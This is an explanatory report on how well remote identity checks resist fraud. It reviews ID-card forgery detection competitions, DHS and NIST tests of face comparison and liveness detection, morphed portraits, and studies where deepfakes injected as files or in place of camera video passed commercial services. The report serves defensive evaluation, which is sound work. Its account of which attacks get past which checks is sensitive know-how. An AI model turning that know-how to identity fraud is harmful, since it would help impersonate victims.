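DHS had run a similar test in 2023, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration. It tested 12 document validation systems on several phones, using 1,000 genuine state-issued cards and 1,000 fakes, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. DHS found that error rates depended on which state issued the card and which phone took the picture. It recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, a limit that NIST later adopted.

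DHS never released the detailed document results, so outsiders can't tell whether products improved between the two tests. Even with those results, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because entry was voluntary, the number of vendors fell from 12 to 7, and a vendor that did badly in 2023 had good reason not to enter again.

SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) gives some indication of how the 2023 systems performed. It cites a DHS study of 3,024 combinations of liveness detection, face comparison and document validation products. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC sells testing services and uses the figures to argue for more testing, but the figures come from DHS.

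The combinations apparently used the products from the 2023 demonstration. In that test, the median passive liveness system made no errors with genuine users, and more than half the face comparison systems matched people to their documents over 99% of the time. If the products were the same, document validation probably caused most of the refusals, and a typical document system may have refused about half of the genuine cards it checked. This is a rough inference, but it is consistent with RIVR, where four systems refused too many genuine documents.

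### What the identity-card competitions add

Academic competitions are more useful for understanding why some detectors do better, because entrants usually describe how they trained theirs. Hochschule Darmstadt and Fraunhofer IGD, two German research institutions, organise the main series with Facephi, a Spanish verification vendor. Teams submit software, and the organisers run it on images the teams never see.

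Researchers apply APCER and BPCER, two error rates from liveness testing, to images of forged and genuine cards. They also report the equal error rate (EER), which is the value of APCER and BPCER at the threshold where they are equal.

*Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition that used 23,851 images of cards from Chile, Guatemala, Mexico and Panama. The attacks were printed copies, pictures on screens, and composites, in which someone had altered part of the card. The test did not include injected images.

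The organisers ranked entries by how many genuine cards each one refused when they set the threshold to let through 10%, 5% and 1% of attacks. The final score is a weighted average of the three BPCERs:

Score = 0.2 × BPCER at 10% APCER + 0.3 × BPCER at 5% APCER + 0.5 × BPCER at 1% APCER

A lower score is better, and the strictest setting counts for half of it. Incode won the track in which teams could use any training data, with a score of 14.76%. Its detector refused 2.56% of genuine cards at the loosest setting and 9.08% at the middle one. At the strictest, it had to refuse 23.04% of genuine cards to keep accepted forgeries down to 1%.

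The table shows some of the entries in that track, along with three baseline detectors that the organisers built for comparison.

| Detector | Training images | EER | BPCER at 1% APCER | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incode | About 218,000, mainly from real use | 6.36% | 23.04% | 14.76% |
| Baseline 1 | About 268,000 private images | 6.07% | 23.64% | 14.80% |
| Baseline 2 | About 120,000: private genuine cards, public attack images | 7.10% | 22.68% | 15.29% |
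| Baseline 3 | About 323,000: private and public images | 8.86% | 27.64% | 19.28% |
| IDVC | About 140,000 private images, mostly of Chilean cards | 23.87% | 76.44% | 67.80% |
| InvestigAI | About 136,000 from public datasets | 34.64% | 94.26% | 85.79% |

The amount of training data explains little of this. InvestigAI trained on slightly more images than Baseline 2 and did far worse. Baseline 2 used images of genuine cards from a private collection, whereas InvestigAI used public datasets, which consist almost entirely of mock-ups. Replacing private attack images with public ones only changed the organisers' score from 14.80% to 15.29%. The scarce training material seems to be images of genuine cards, and Tapia and colleagues reach much the same conclusion.

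The teams used different models as well as different data, so this was not a controlled experiment. The organisers built both the baselines and the test set, so their private training images may resemble the test images unusually closely. IDVC's result suggests private data is not enough by itself. Apart from the Chilean cards, its collection had only about 250 images for each of three other countries.

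In the competition's other track, every team trained on the same 12,000 images of ID cards for invented people, based on designs from 24 countries. The winner had an equal error rate of 11.34% and a score of 40.48%. The training set contained no Panamanian cards, which were the hardest in the test. The two tracks' scores are not directly comparable. The organisers counted 8,000 test images as genuine in this track but 5,000 in the open one, apparently because only the open track treated plastic reprints as attacks.

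*First Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (Tapia, Damer and colleagues, 2024) reports that ten teams registered for the first edition. The best entry's equal error rate (EER) fell from 21.87% in 2024 to 6.36% in 2025 on the same test images. Progress is harder to judge than these scores suggest, because the organisers' own baselines had already beaten every entry in 2024 by a wide margin, and in 2025 Incode only just beat the best baseline. The improvement may therefore owe more to the arrival of a company with a large private collection than to better methods.

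Incode won both tracks in 2026, when more than 63 teams registered and the contest added passports. *The Third Competition on Document Forgery Detection on ID-Cards and Passports* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2026) reports winning scores of 27.82% in the track based on synthetic data and 68.71% in the one with more varied attacks. Because the documents and attacks had changed since the year before, the second score isn't evidence that detectors deteriorated, though it is much worse than Incode's earlier 14.76%. It suggests that a detector can do well on one collection of cards and badly on a more varied one.

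### Mock-ups, and a test on unseen cards

Das and colleagues audited the public datasets of forged identity documents released between 2019 and 2025. Only one contains material from real documents. It consists of 48,400 small patches cut from Spanish identity cards, contributed by only 30 people. The largest dataset, with 837,060 images, is entirely synthetic, and none of its documents were photographed. The most widely used family of datasets shows laminated paper mock-ups, some with holograms that no government uses.

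The datasets also cover a narrow range of attacks. Most include either copies shown to a camera or digital edits. *FantasyID* (Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) contains AI-altered faces and text on invented cards, but no printed or on-screen copies. None of the audited datasets combines physical copies, digital edits and fully AI-generated documents. Some newer collections fill other gaps. Microblink's *FREUID Challenge*, a 2026 competition, covers seven types of Asian and African documents, some with Arabic script.

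Das and colleagues call the difference between these benchmarks and live use the "Reality Gap". A customer may photograph a worn card with an old phone, the document may come from a country missing from the training data, and the app may compress the picture before sending it. A detector that scores very well on clean mock-ups has been tested under few of these conditions.

The researchers tested how well nine public models worked on new cards. They made 140 synthetic cards with AI-edited details, printed them on plastic and photographed each with four devices, which produced 560 attack images. They then added 136 images of genuine documents. Five of the models were detectors that other researchers had developed or that the team had adapted for forged documents. The other four were general chatbots, which the team asked for a verdict and a level of confidence.

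At the standard threshold, the models accepted between 24% and 37% of the forgeries. (The survey's abstract puts even the best models above 25%, but the two lowest results are 24.29% and 25.00%.) When stricter thresholds held the APCER, the share of forgeries accepted, to 1%, every model rejected more than 70% of the genuine documents.

The chatbots generally distinguished forged from genuine documents better than the specialist detectors did. GPT-5 accepted 37% of the forgeries and refused 6% of the genuine documents. One specialist detector accepted 32% of the forgeries but refused 82% of the genuine documents, which is worse than guessing. In training, it had learned to recognise something about the old datasets that did not carry over to the new cards.

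GPT-5 Mini rejected none of the 136 genuine documents, but it accepted 37% of the forgeries. With its threshold tightened to let through only 1% of forgeries, it rejected 94% of genuine documents.

The test was small, and four photographs of the same card are not four independent forgeries. The chatbots were already older models when they were tested on 1 June 2026, so current ones may do better. The results are a warning to anyone who plans to use a public detector or a chatbot to check IDs. But the researchers didn't test any of the commercial systems from RIVR, so the results don't contradict the low error rates of the best commercial product.

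### Why new cards and new image generators cause trouble

A detector learns whatever separates genuine from forged images in its training set. This can include real signs of forgery, such as printer dots, but also accidental features of the dataset. If all the genuine examples are plastic cards on one desk and all the forgeries are paper copies on another, the detector may learn to recognise the desk. It will then do well on more images from the same source and fail on images from a new source. Das and colleagues raise a similar concern that a detector trained on mock-ups may learn the peculiarities of a template instead of evidence that a card is authentic.

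Software can also misjudge types of card that it wasn't trained on. A pale background or an unusual font may be an error on a Chilean card but correct on a Panamanian one, and software trained without genuine Panamanian cards can't make that distinction. The same problem arises when a country redesigns its licence, so a bank's error rate can rise suddenly even though neither the software nor the attackers have changed.

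Image generators change the traces that an edit leaves. Older editing often left a sharp boundary around a pasted face, which many detectors rely on finding, but newer methods blend the edges. The DeepID Challenge, a 2025 competition, tested how much this matters for digital edits. Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues (2025) point out that such edits are often confined to small areas, such as a name, a date or the portrait.

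Das and colleagues report that two general-purpose forgery detectors averaged 24% to 31% across their two error rates on altered text, but 37% to 58% on swapped faces. Guessing would produce 50%. The 26 competing teams did better with detectors adapted to identity documents, which the organisers also tested on 20,000 private images of real IDs. But no team could reliably locate small text edits with smoothly blended edges. This weakness matters because changing one digit in a date of birth can make a 17-year-old appear to be an adult.

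Detectors in live use also miss new forgery methods. Das and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a team led by Jinxing Li grouped 20,448 real Canadian IDs by visual similarity, without telling the software which were false. The groups exposed 276 frauds, of which existing detectors had missed 222, or 80%. The detectors' DFAR can't be estimated from this figure, because the count omits frauds that neither method found. The experiment still shows that comparing applications for suspicious resemblances can expose forgeries that pass when software judges each card alone, since a forger who has a successful template will probably use it again.

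Adapting a detector to a new country may not require much data. Das and colleagues cite work by Rocamora and others on cards from Chile, Honduras, Nicaragua and El Salvador, in which genuine cards from 50 people in a new country were enough to reduce the average EER to 3.10%. The attacks were only printed copies and pictures on screens, so this doesn't solve the problem of new image generators. But it suggests that a vendor entering a new market could close much of the performance gap with cards from a few dozen volunteers, if it can lawfully keep the pictures.

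### Why training data is scarce

A photograph of an identity card contains a name, a face, a date of birth and a document number, so privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restrict how organisations may collect, store and share it. A public collection of 100,000 genuine passports would be very useful for training forgery detectors, but it would be even more useful to identity thieves.

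Researchers print fictitious identity cards, while vendors can build private collections from their customers' applications, within the limits of the law and their contracts. These collections give established vendors a large advantage. They also make the vendors' claims hard to check, because outsiders can't inspect the images behind a published accuracy figure. Rules on sending personal data across borders also make it harder to develop a detector that works in many countries.

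Technical methods of protecting cardholders' privacy remove some of the evidence a detector could use. The Spanish dataset contains cards cut into small patches, which makes it harder to identify the holder. But software given only patches can't check the layout or whether the details on different parts of the card agree. Synthetic cards protect everyone's privacy, but a detector trained on them may learn features specific to synthetic cards.

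For testing, though not for training, a better compromise is to keep the real documents in one place and run the software there, as DHS and the competition organisers do. The organisers can then publish error rates without publishing anyone's passport. But a team with a poor score can't look at the forgeries its detector missed, so it doesn't learn what to fix.

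## How often do face comparison and liveness detection accept an impostor?

A thief with a stolen, genuine passport doesn't need to forge a document, so face comparison and liveness detection have to stop him. Face comparison is very reliable when nobody disguises their face. In the latest DHS test, the best product wrongly matched two different people only 26 times in nearly 8 million comparisons. Liveness detection has to catch a thief who shows the camera a picture or mask of the passport's owner, and products vary widely in how well they do this. One product stopped every attack in the DHS test, but 11 of the 12 passive systems accepted too many to pass. In a 2022 study, deepfakes got past most of the commercial services researchers tested, but the researchers submitted them as files or in place of the camera's video, rather than showing them to a camera.

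### How software compares two faces

The software finds the face in each picture, locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and uses them to rotate and crop the face into a standard position. A neural network then converts each cropped face into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on photographs of many people, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person produce similar embeddings and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones.

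A common way to score two lists, a and b, is cosine similarity:

Similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the faces are unrelated. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a selfie that scores 0.65 against the passport portrait is a match and one that scores 0.15 is not. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) uses this technique to check that the same face stays in view throughout a video session.

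The portrait on an identity document may be ten years old, small and overprinted with a security pattern, so the face comparison threshold has to allow for large differences between two pictures of the same person.

The service described in *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) accepts an applicant only if face comparison and liveness detection both succeed, because a high face comparison score doesn't show that anyone was in front of the camera. Someone with a stolen passport should be able to pass face comparison with a sharp photograph of its owner, or liveness detection with their own face, so the check's security depends on how hard it is to pass both at once.

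### Selfies and documents in the DHS test

The first track of the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), the DHS programme that also tested document checks, tested systems that compare selfies with identity documents. It involved 16 vendors, 1,632 volunteers and three models of phone, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten systems met all the pass marks and five met all the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Paravision, Aware, Incode and Shufti have identified themselves as four of those five vendors.

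Paravision reported 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons, a rate of about 1 in 300,000. DHS would get that total by comparing every volunteer's selfie from each of the three phones with every other volunteer's document (1,632 × 1,631 × 3 is about 7.99 million). If DHS did this, the "impostors" were volunteers whose selfies a computer later paired with other people's documents, and none of them was trying to look like anyone else.

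Three systems wrongly rejected more than half of genuine users, which is a false non-match rate (FNMR) above 50%. Yevgeniy Sirotin, a researcher at the test facility, said that the cause may have been configuration or trouble processing the images. Some systems failed at an earlier step because they couldn't crop the portrait out of the picture of the document, though the selfies caused little trouble. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* described the same cropping problem in the programme's predecessor, so it seems to be a persistent weakness.

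DHS also measured the false match rate (FMR) for pairs of people with similar demographics. For the median system, it was about 11 times higher than for random pairs, and Biometric Update counted only seven of the 16 systems with an acceptable rate. This measure is more relevant to a bank because random pairs include many people nobody would confuse, such as a young woman and an old man, while a thief using a stolen passport will normally avoid one that belongs to someone of the other sex or twice his age.

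Shufti reported 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of similar people, or 1 in 5,000. Paravision's system was the only one of the five leaders to stay below 1 in 10,000. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* calls these pairs "look-alike" impostors, which overstates their resemblance a little. Two men of the same age and race are usually easy to tell apart, and a thief who had found a victim he resembled would be accepted more often than either rate suggests.

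These rates are still very low. If all of the bank's 1,000 attackers used their own faces with stolen passports of demographically similar people, Shufti's system would be expected to accept an average of 0.2 of them a year, which means none in most years. It would wrongly refuse up to about 670 of the 99,000 genuine applicants (an FNMR of up to 0.68%), and Paravision's would refuse up to about 80 (up to 0.08%). A thief who simply holds up someone else's passport will almost certainly fail against a good product, so he has to change what the camera sees or what is on the document.

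### Morphed portraits

A morph is a photograph that blends two or more faces. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025) explains that a morph can look similar enough to each contributor that face recognition software or a border guard accepts both. If a passport carries a morph, two people can use it.

A morph can match two people because its embedding can be similar to both of theirs. Suppose the two people's embeddings are unrelated, with a similarity of 0. An embedding exactly halfway between them would have a similarity of about 0.71 with each, well above a threshold of 0.4. Real morphs blend the pictures instead of the embeddings, so their scores won't follow this calculation exactly. But a threshold loose enough to match a person with their ten-year-old portrait can also accept a face that is partly someone else's. Morphs work best when the two people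 are of the same sex and race and about the same age.

Many passport authorities let applicants supply their own photographs, and an authority that accepts a morph will issue a genuine passport with a false portrait. This is particularly difficult for a remote check to detect because the document and its signed chip are authentic, the records exist, and a live person matches the portrait. Ngan and Grother add that an attacker can put a morph on a fake document. A blended selfie could also match a genuine portrait, which is one possible explanation for the 47 accounts in Amsterdam.

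NIST measures vulnerability to morphs as the share of morphs that match both contributors when the threshold gives a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 (*FATE MORPH*, the page for its continuing evaluation). In a 2026 update, NIST's Mei Ngan showed results for five leading developers. Over seven years their algorithms had become much better at recognising people, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little if at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. This isn't very surprising, because a morph contains features of both people, and better recognition helps the software find them.

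Separate software can look for morphs. Some detectors examine only the suspect photograph for flaws, such as odd textures around the iris or nostrils. Ngan and Grother report that these detectors can work well on the morphing methods in their training data but often do very poorly on others. Differential detectors compare the suspect photograph with a second picture known to be genuine, such as one from an airport gate, and their accuracy is more consistent across methods. In a remote check, the second picture is a selfie from the applicant's phone, which could also be false.

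One of the best differential detectors in NIST's tests currently catches about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1 in 100 genuine photographs. Its usefulness depends on how common morphs are, which nobody knows. If 1 in 10,000 passport photographs were a morph, a million applications would include 100 morphs. The detector would catch about 72 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 genuine photographs, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Ngan suggested running such detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards, which seems sensible at these error rates. She also hoped that morphs would become less of a problem if developers trained their algorithms to tell twins apart.

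### What passive and active liveness detection can observe

Passive liveness detection uses only the picture or video it receives. A still image can show the texture of paper, wavy interference from a screen, the edge of a tablet, or skin that reflects light like silicone. With video, the software can also check whether the face changes naturally between frames. The software can run on a server after the picture arrives, but it has little evidence of an attack if the picture has no visible flaws.

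Active detection creates new evidence during the session. If the app asks the applicant to turn her head, a real head reveals the side of the nose and an ear, while a flat photograph only looks narrower when turned. Choosing the instruction at random also makes a prerecorded video harder to use, because the attacker doesn't know which movements to record. Some systems use light instead. *Seeing is Living?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier research in which a phone's screen shines random colours on the user's face and the camera captures the reflection.

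*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) mentions distance sensors, which would detect that a screen is flat, and near-infrared light, which skin may reflect differently from other materials. But a bank can't assume that its customers' phones have this hardware or that an app can use it.

Active checks take longer, and an honest user may misunderstand an instruction or be unable to follow it. They add security only if the attacker can't produce the requested response. Asking users to turn their heads was a good test against printed photographs, but an attacker can now turn his own head while software replaces his face with the victim's.

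### NIST's 2023 test of passive software

In early 2023, NIST tested 82 prototype passive algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 genuine ones. The attacks were of nine publicly known types, but Ngan and colleagues described only those that several developers could detect well. They left the others unnamed, partly to discourage developers from tuning their software to specific attacks.

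Five of the nine attack types could be used to impersonate someone. For each of these, the table shows the best result any algorithm achieved, first with the threshold set to refuse 1% of genuine images and then with it set to accept 1% of attacks. NIST also cropped the pictures of photos and screens to hide the edges and the attacker's hands.

| Attack | Attack images | Lowest APCER at a BPCER of 1% | Lowest BPCER at an APCER of 1% |
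|---|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% |
| Photo or screen, edges out of view | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% |
| Unnamed (type 7) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Unnamed (type 1) | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Unnamed (type 4) | 619 | 13% | 20% |

The best algorithms made almost no errors on some attacks, including a fairly elaborate mask, but every algorithm had trouble with others. On type 4 attacks, even the best algorithm rejected a fifth of genuine users when set to accept only 1% of attacks.

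A bank can expect worse results than these, because it normally buys one algorithm and no single algorithm was best in every row. NIST found that the summed scores of four of the more accurate algorithms beat the best individual algorithm on every type of impersonation attack, which makes sense if the algorithms miss different attacks. Buying several products would cost more, but it may be cheaper than waiting for one that can detect every attack.

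Every algorithm made more errors on the cropped images, where the edges and hands were out of view, and some made many more. The algorithms that made many more had probably learned to recognise a tablet or a hand in addition to the signs of a copied face, much as a document detector can learn to recognise the desk under the card. A test in which every attack has a visible border will therefore make liveness detection look better than it is.

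NIST also tested 27 of the algorithms on detecting evasion, in which people try not to be recognised as themselves. This matters for identity checks when someone who has been banned applies again under another name. The algorithms were generally worse at detecting evasion than impersonation, even on the same attacks. The best algorithm missed 62% of type 4 attacks at a BPCER of 1%.

Many algorithms did better with video than with a still from the same session, but NIST had only 79 videos of impersonation attacks, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The pictures came from a fixed colour camera, not customers' phones, and showed cooperative people with neutral expressions. The test excluded active detection, special hardware and injected images, and its figures are now more than three years old.

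### DHS's tests of complete products

The DHS demonstration that tested document checks in 2023 also had a liveness track. Biometric Update reported that two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, but one system missed 88% of the attacks with screens and prints, where the median was 2%. One of the successful passive systems came from ID R&D and met the 3% BPCER pass mark on both Android phones tested, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*. Idemia Public Security said that its system caught every attack in each gender, race and skin-tone group. Biometric Update noted that error rates for genuine users were a more common weakness.

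The RIVR results of March 2026 are the most useful current evidence. According to Paravision (2026), DHS tested six active and 12 passive systems with 645 volunteers and the same three phones as in the face comparison track. It grouped the attacks into three classes by the effort they required: cheap attacks such as printouts and screens (class A), attacks such as masks and cut-out photographs (class B), and attacks using specialised hardware or other expensive methods (class C).

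Only one of the 12 passive systems, Paravision's, met the pass mark for accepted attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Eight of the 12 met the pass mark for genuine users, so most worked well for genuine users but accepted too many attacks. Paravision says the next-best passive system's APCER was eight times that of Paravision's system, which would put it at about 14%.

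Three of the six active systems accepted few enough attacks to pass. Of these, Identy.io's system accepted none, which Biometric Update confirms was the best result of the 18, but it missed the pass mark for genuine users by one percentage point. Idemia's was the only active system to meet every pass mark.

| System | Track | Attacks accepted (APCER) | Genuine users refused (BPCER) | Reported time |
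|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | About 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% | Under 20 seconds |

Identy.io's 6% seems to be its iPhone result. In *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), the company reports 3.4% for Android phones. If all 645 volunteers used the system, the difference between 6% and the 5% pass mark is six or seven people, which could easily be chance. The 0% also has a margin of error. A system that stops 100 out of 100 independent attacks could still plausibly have a true APCER of 3%.

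Paravision says its result shows that passive detection no longer has to be weaker than active detection. That is fair for its own product, which did better than Idemia's on both error rates, but the results for the other 11 passive systems suggest the opposite. The company's claim to be ten times faster than the best active system is less sound, because DHS timed the whole transaction for active systems but only the software's processing time for passive ones, which leaves out the time a customer needs to take the selfie.

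The results don't show whether asking users to move helps, either. Identy.io's system was in the active track, yet the company says the system requires no gestures. DHS seems to have used "active" for tests of the whole capture process with real users, and "passive" for tests of software on images already captured. The active systems may have done better because they controlled how the phone took the picture.

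Aware entered both tracks, and its two products had different weaknesses. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that the passive product stopped every class C attack but accepted too many attacks to pass, so the ones it accepted must have been in the cheaper classes, A and B. The active product stopped every class A and class B attack, so any it accepted were in class C. More expensive attacks are evidently not always harder for software to detect, and a bank that tests a product only with elaborate masks could miss a weakness to printed photographs.

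The share of attacks that the whole check accepts (the IAPAR) can't be higher than the liveness system's APCER for the same attacks, because an impostor has to pass liveness detection first. On the attacks in RIVR, the three systems in the table would stay within NIST's 7% limit with any face comparison algorithm. A system with an APCER of 14% would need face comparison to refuse at least half of the attacks that passed liveness detection to meet the limit. That is unlikely if the attacker is holding up a clear picture of the victim, because a good face comparison algorithm should match it to the victim.

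### Deepfakes submitted to commercial services

RIVR's attack classes cover physical objects and screens. In 2022, Li and colleagues published LiveBugger, a framework for testing commercial liveness checks with deepfakes. Penn State's *Deepfakes expose vulnerabilities in certain facial recognition technology* calls the work the first systematic study of its kind in real-world settings. The main tests covered six large Chinese cloud services, whose names the researchers withheld. Other companies build these services into their own apps, so a weakness in one service can affect many apps.

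The researchers assumed that an attacker had a single photograph of the victim. They used six deepfake methods. Some put the victim's face over someone else's in a video (face swapping), and others animated the victim's photograph (face reenactment). The researchers submitted the deepfakes to the services as files instead of showing them to a camera.

A fake succeeded only if it passed liveness detection, any deepfake detection the service had, and face comparison. The table shows results for the most successful methods.

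| Type of check | Services tested | Deepfakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Single image | 5 | 56% and 78% at two services, over 95% at two others |
| Video without instructions | 5 | Over 40% at every service, over 90% at one |
| Video with spoken digits | 4 | Over 60% at one service, about 60% at another that checked lip movements |
| Video with requested movements | 2 | Up to 80% at one service |

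Face comparison rejected very few of the fakes. In one set of tests on two services, it matched 93% to 100% of them to the victim. A low false match rate (FMR) doesn't protect against these fakes, because the researchers made them from the victim's own picture.

Random instructions added little security. One vendor said its service checked lip movements, but the service accepted videos in which the lips didn't move at all. At another service, attacks succeeded about 80% of the time whether it asked for one movement or four. These are failures of particular products, and a service that properly checked speech against the lips should do better. Still, the one service that did check lip movements rejected every mismatched video but accepted about 60% of the fakes whose lips matched the digits.

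Only two of the six services had a separate deepfake detector. One of these detectors passed about 60% of the fake videos made with the best method but only 37% of genuine videos, so it was more likely to reject a genuine video than one of those fakes.

The genuine images came from a public dataset of social media pictures, and many failed because of brightness or posture. A customer who follows an app's instructions would normally do better, so the low pass rates for genuine media don't measure the services' BPCERs. This also makes it less remarkable that fakes passed more often than genuine images at two of the services.

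The researchers also submitted files to services outside this group, from Germany, France and South Korea. The attacks succeeded 84% of the time against the German vendor's basic check, 82% against its version with movements, 90% against the French service and 52% against the South Korean one. The German vendor had passed tests under ISO/IEC's standard for liveness detection, which covers only attacks shown to a camera.

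In phone apps, the researchers replaced the camera's video with a deepfake. Three of four vendors' demonstration apps accepted it in most attempts. So did all four consumer apps tested, which belonged to an airline, an insurer, a financial company and a city's citizen-card service. The researchers used volunteers' accounts with permission. They told the affected vendors, one of which then announced a deepfake detection project.

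Recordings of ordinary presentation attacks, such as a photograph or a video replayed on a screen, rarely fooled the same cloud services. The contrast with the deepfakes suggests that the services' liveness detection relied heavily on traces of paper and screens, which a deepfake submitted as a file doesn't contain. But the deepfakes also differed from the replays in content, and Li and colleagues didn't test deepfakes played on a screen in front of a camera. The high success rates are evidence about submitted files and replaced video, and they would probably be much lower for a deepfake shown on a tablet.

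A bank also couldn't use these percentages to estimate its risk today, because both deepfakes and detectors have changed a great deal since 2022.

### Live face swaps and requests to move

The deepfake methods in the 2022 study needed time to produce a video. Newer face-swapping software works in real time, so an attacker can respond to instructions as they appear. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, argues that this defeats active liveness detection, because the attacker makes the requested movement and the software shows the victim's face making it.

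The October 2026 study by Firc and colleagues suggests this conclusion is too strong, because a live face swap can follow an instruction but look worse as it does. The researchers built a system that asks for random gestures and uses a passive detector to look for flaws in the video during each one. Six volunteers took part in 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks, in which they impersonated 24 people with two face-swapping programs. The researchers injected the swapped video rather than showing it to a camera.

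The system accepted 2 of the 72 attacks, an APCER of 2.8%, and refused 4 of the 36 genuine sessions, a BPCER of 11.1%. These counts are too small to give precise rates. Even if every session were independent, the true APCER could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to nearly 10%, and the uncertainty is greater because the sessions involved only six people. The researchers also left out sessions that timed out. Counting these as refusals could lower the APCER and raise the BPCER.

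To find out whether the gestures helped, the researchers compared how well the passive detector separated attacks from genuine sessions while the user held still and while they moved. They measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.878 for the two seconds of holding still and 0.988 for the average over all the gestures.

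Part of that improvement may have come from having more video, since the researchers compared one short segment with the average of five or more. The gains for individual types of gesture were smaller and statistically uncertain. Turning or leaning the head raised the AUC from 0.847 to 0.927 against one program and from 0.910 to 0.943 against the other, while smiling and other expressions made little difference. A bank might get much of the benefit by recording a longer video, but the study didn't test that.

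Response time also helped distinguish attacks from genuine sessions. The median time to complete a gesture was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions and 3.6 or 4.0 seconds in attacks, depending on the program. Much of the delay may come from the face-swapping software, so a faster computer could reduce it. Response time alone gave an AUC of 0.732, which is too low to decide who gets an account, but it could supplement other evidence.

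Asking users to cover part of the face with a hand made detection worse against one of the programs, lowering the AUC from 0.910 to 0.840. Earlier research had found that such requests exposed fakes. The program's feature for handling objects in front of the face may explain the difference, but Firc and colleagues couldn't confirm this because they didn't test the program with the feature turned off. If the feature is the cause, a gesture that worked when a vendor chose it can stop exposing fakes after attackers update their software, and the vendor won't find out unless it keeps testing.

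## Why can an injected video pass where a mask or a photo fails?

An attacker has to hold a mask or a photo up to a real camera, and the picture usually contains some trace of silicone, paper or a screen. An injected video bypasses the camera, so it can lack these traces. Software can still look for flaws in the face or for evidence that no camera took the video, but most of that evidence comes from the applicant's phone or computer, which an attacker can alter. Two surveys of phone apps found that many made the problem worse by relying on results calculated on the phone. One published injection detector rejected about 15% of genuine users at a setting that still let through 10% of attacks.

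### The applicant controls the camera

*Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) divides face checks into three kinds by where the software captures and compares the face. At a border gate, the authority owns the camera and can guard it. In face unlock, the phone compares the face in a protected part of its hardware, and the picture never leaves the device. In a remote identity check, the applicant's phone takes the picture and a server checks it.

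The third arrangement has neither a guarded camera nor protected hardware. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't control the server but completely controls the phone, including its operating system and the app. This is realistic because the attacker doesn't need the victim's phone. They can install the bank's app on their own phone and modify it beforehand.

The server receives a video and information about it, such as which camera took it and when. All of this comes from a device that may belong to the attacker. Encrypting the connection stops outsiders from tampering with the video on its way to the server, but it doesn't help if the applicant is the one tampering.

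Carta (2025) explains in *Injection attack* that an attacker would rather inject a deepfake of the victim than play it on a tablet in front of the phone, because the best liveness systems now detect screens easily and filming a screen makes the picture worse. Injection avoids both problems, since the software receives the video at close to its original quality and there is no screen to detect. The only evidence of forgery left in the picture is the face itself. Carta directs a laboratory that tests these defences and edited CEN/TS 18099, a European specification for testing them.

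This explanation fits the results of Li and colleagues, whose deepfakes often passed services that rejected nearly all recordings of photographs and screens. Liveness detection can still stop a crude injected video because, as Temoshok and colleagues point out, the video has to look convincing as well as reach the server. But they conclude that liveness detection isn't sufficient, and that every type of remote check is vulnerable in some way. That includes video calls with trained staff, who also see only what the applicant's device sends them.

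Chris Allgrove, chief technology officer of the test laboratory Ingenium, called liveness detection "fairly mature" and injection the industry's main fear for 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*. "Fairly mature" seems too generous, given that 11 of the 12 passive systems in the latest DHS test accepted too many presented attacks. It is a fair description of the best products, though, and attackers have more reason to try injection against a bank that buys one.

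Allgrove also said that injection is a little harder to start but much easier to scale up. Someone who makes a silicone mask can impersonate only one person and has to wear it every time, but once an attacker has set up a way to inject video, they can impersonate someone else by changing the file.

Injection works on documents too, although the DHS test of forged cards doesn't seem to have covered it. NIST's guidelines require providers to capture the document live and check that it is physically present, but the evidence for both again comes from the applicant's device.

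### How the fake gets in, and what it shows

Carta divides an injection attack into the injection method, which is how the attacker gets false media into the system, and the attack instrument, which is the media itself. The attacker can either supply pictures from a false or modified camera that the app treats as real, or replace a real camera's pictures before they reach the software that checks them. The instrument can be a stolen recording of the victim, an altered recording such as a face swap, or an entirely artificial face.

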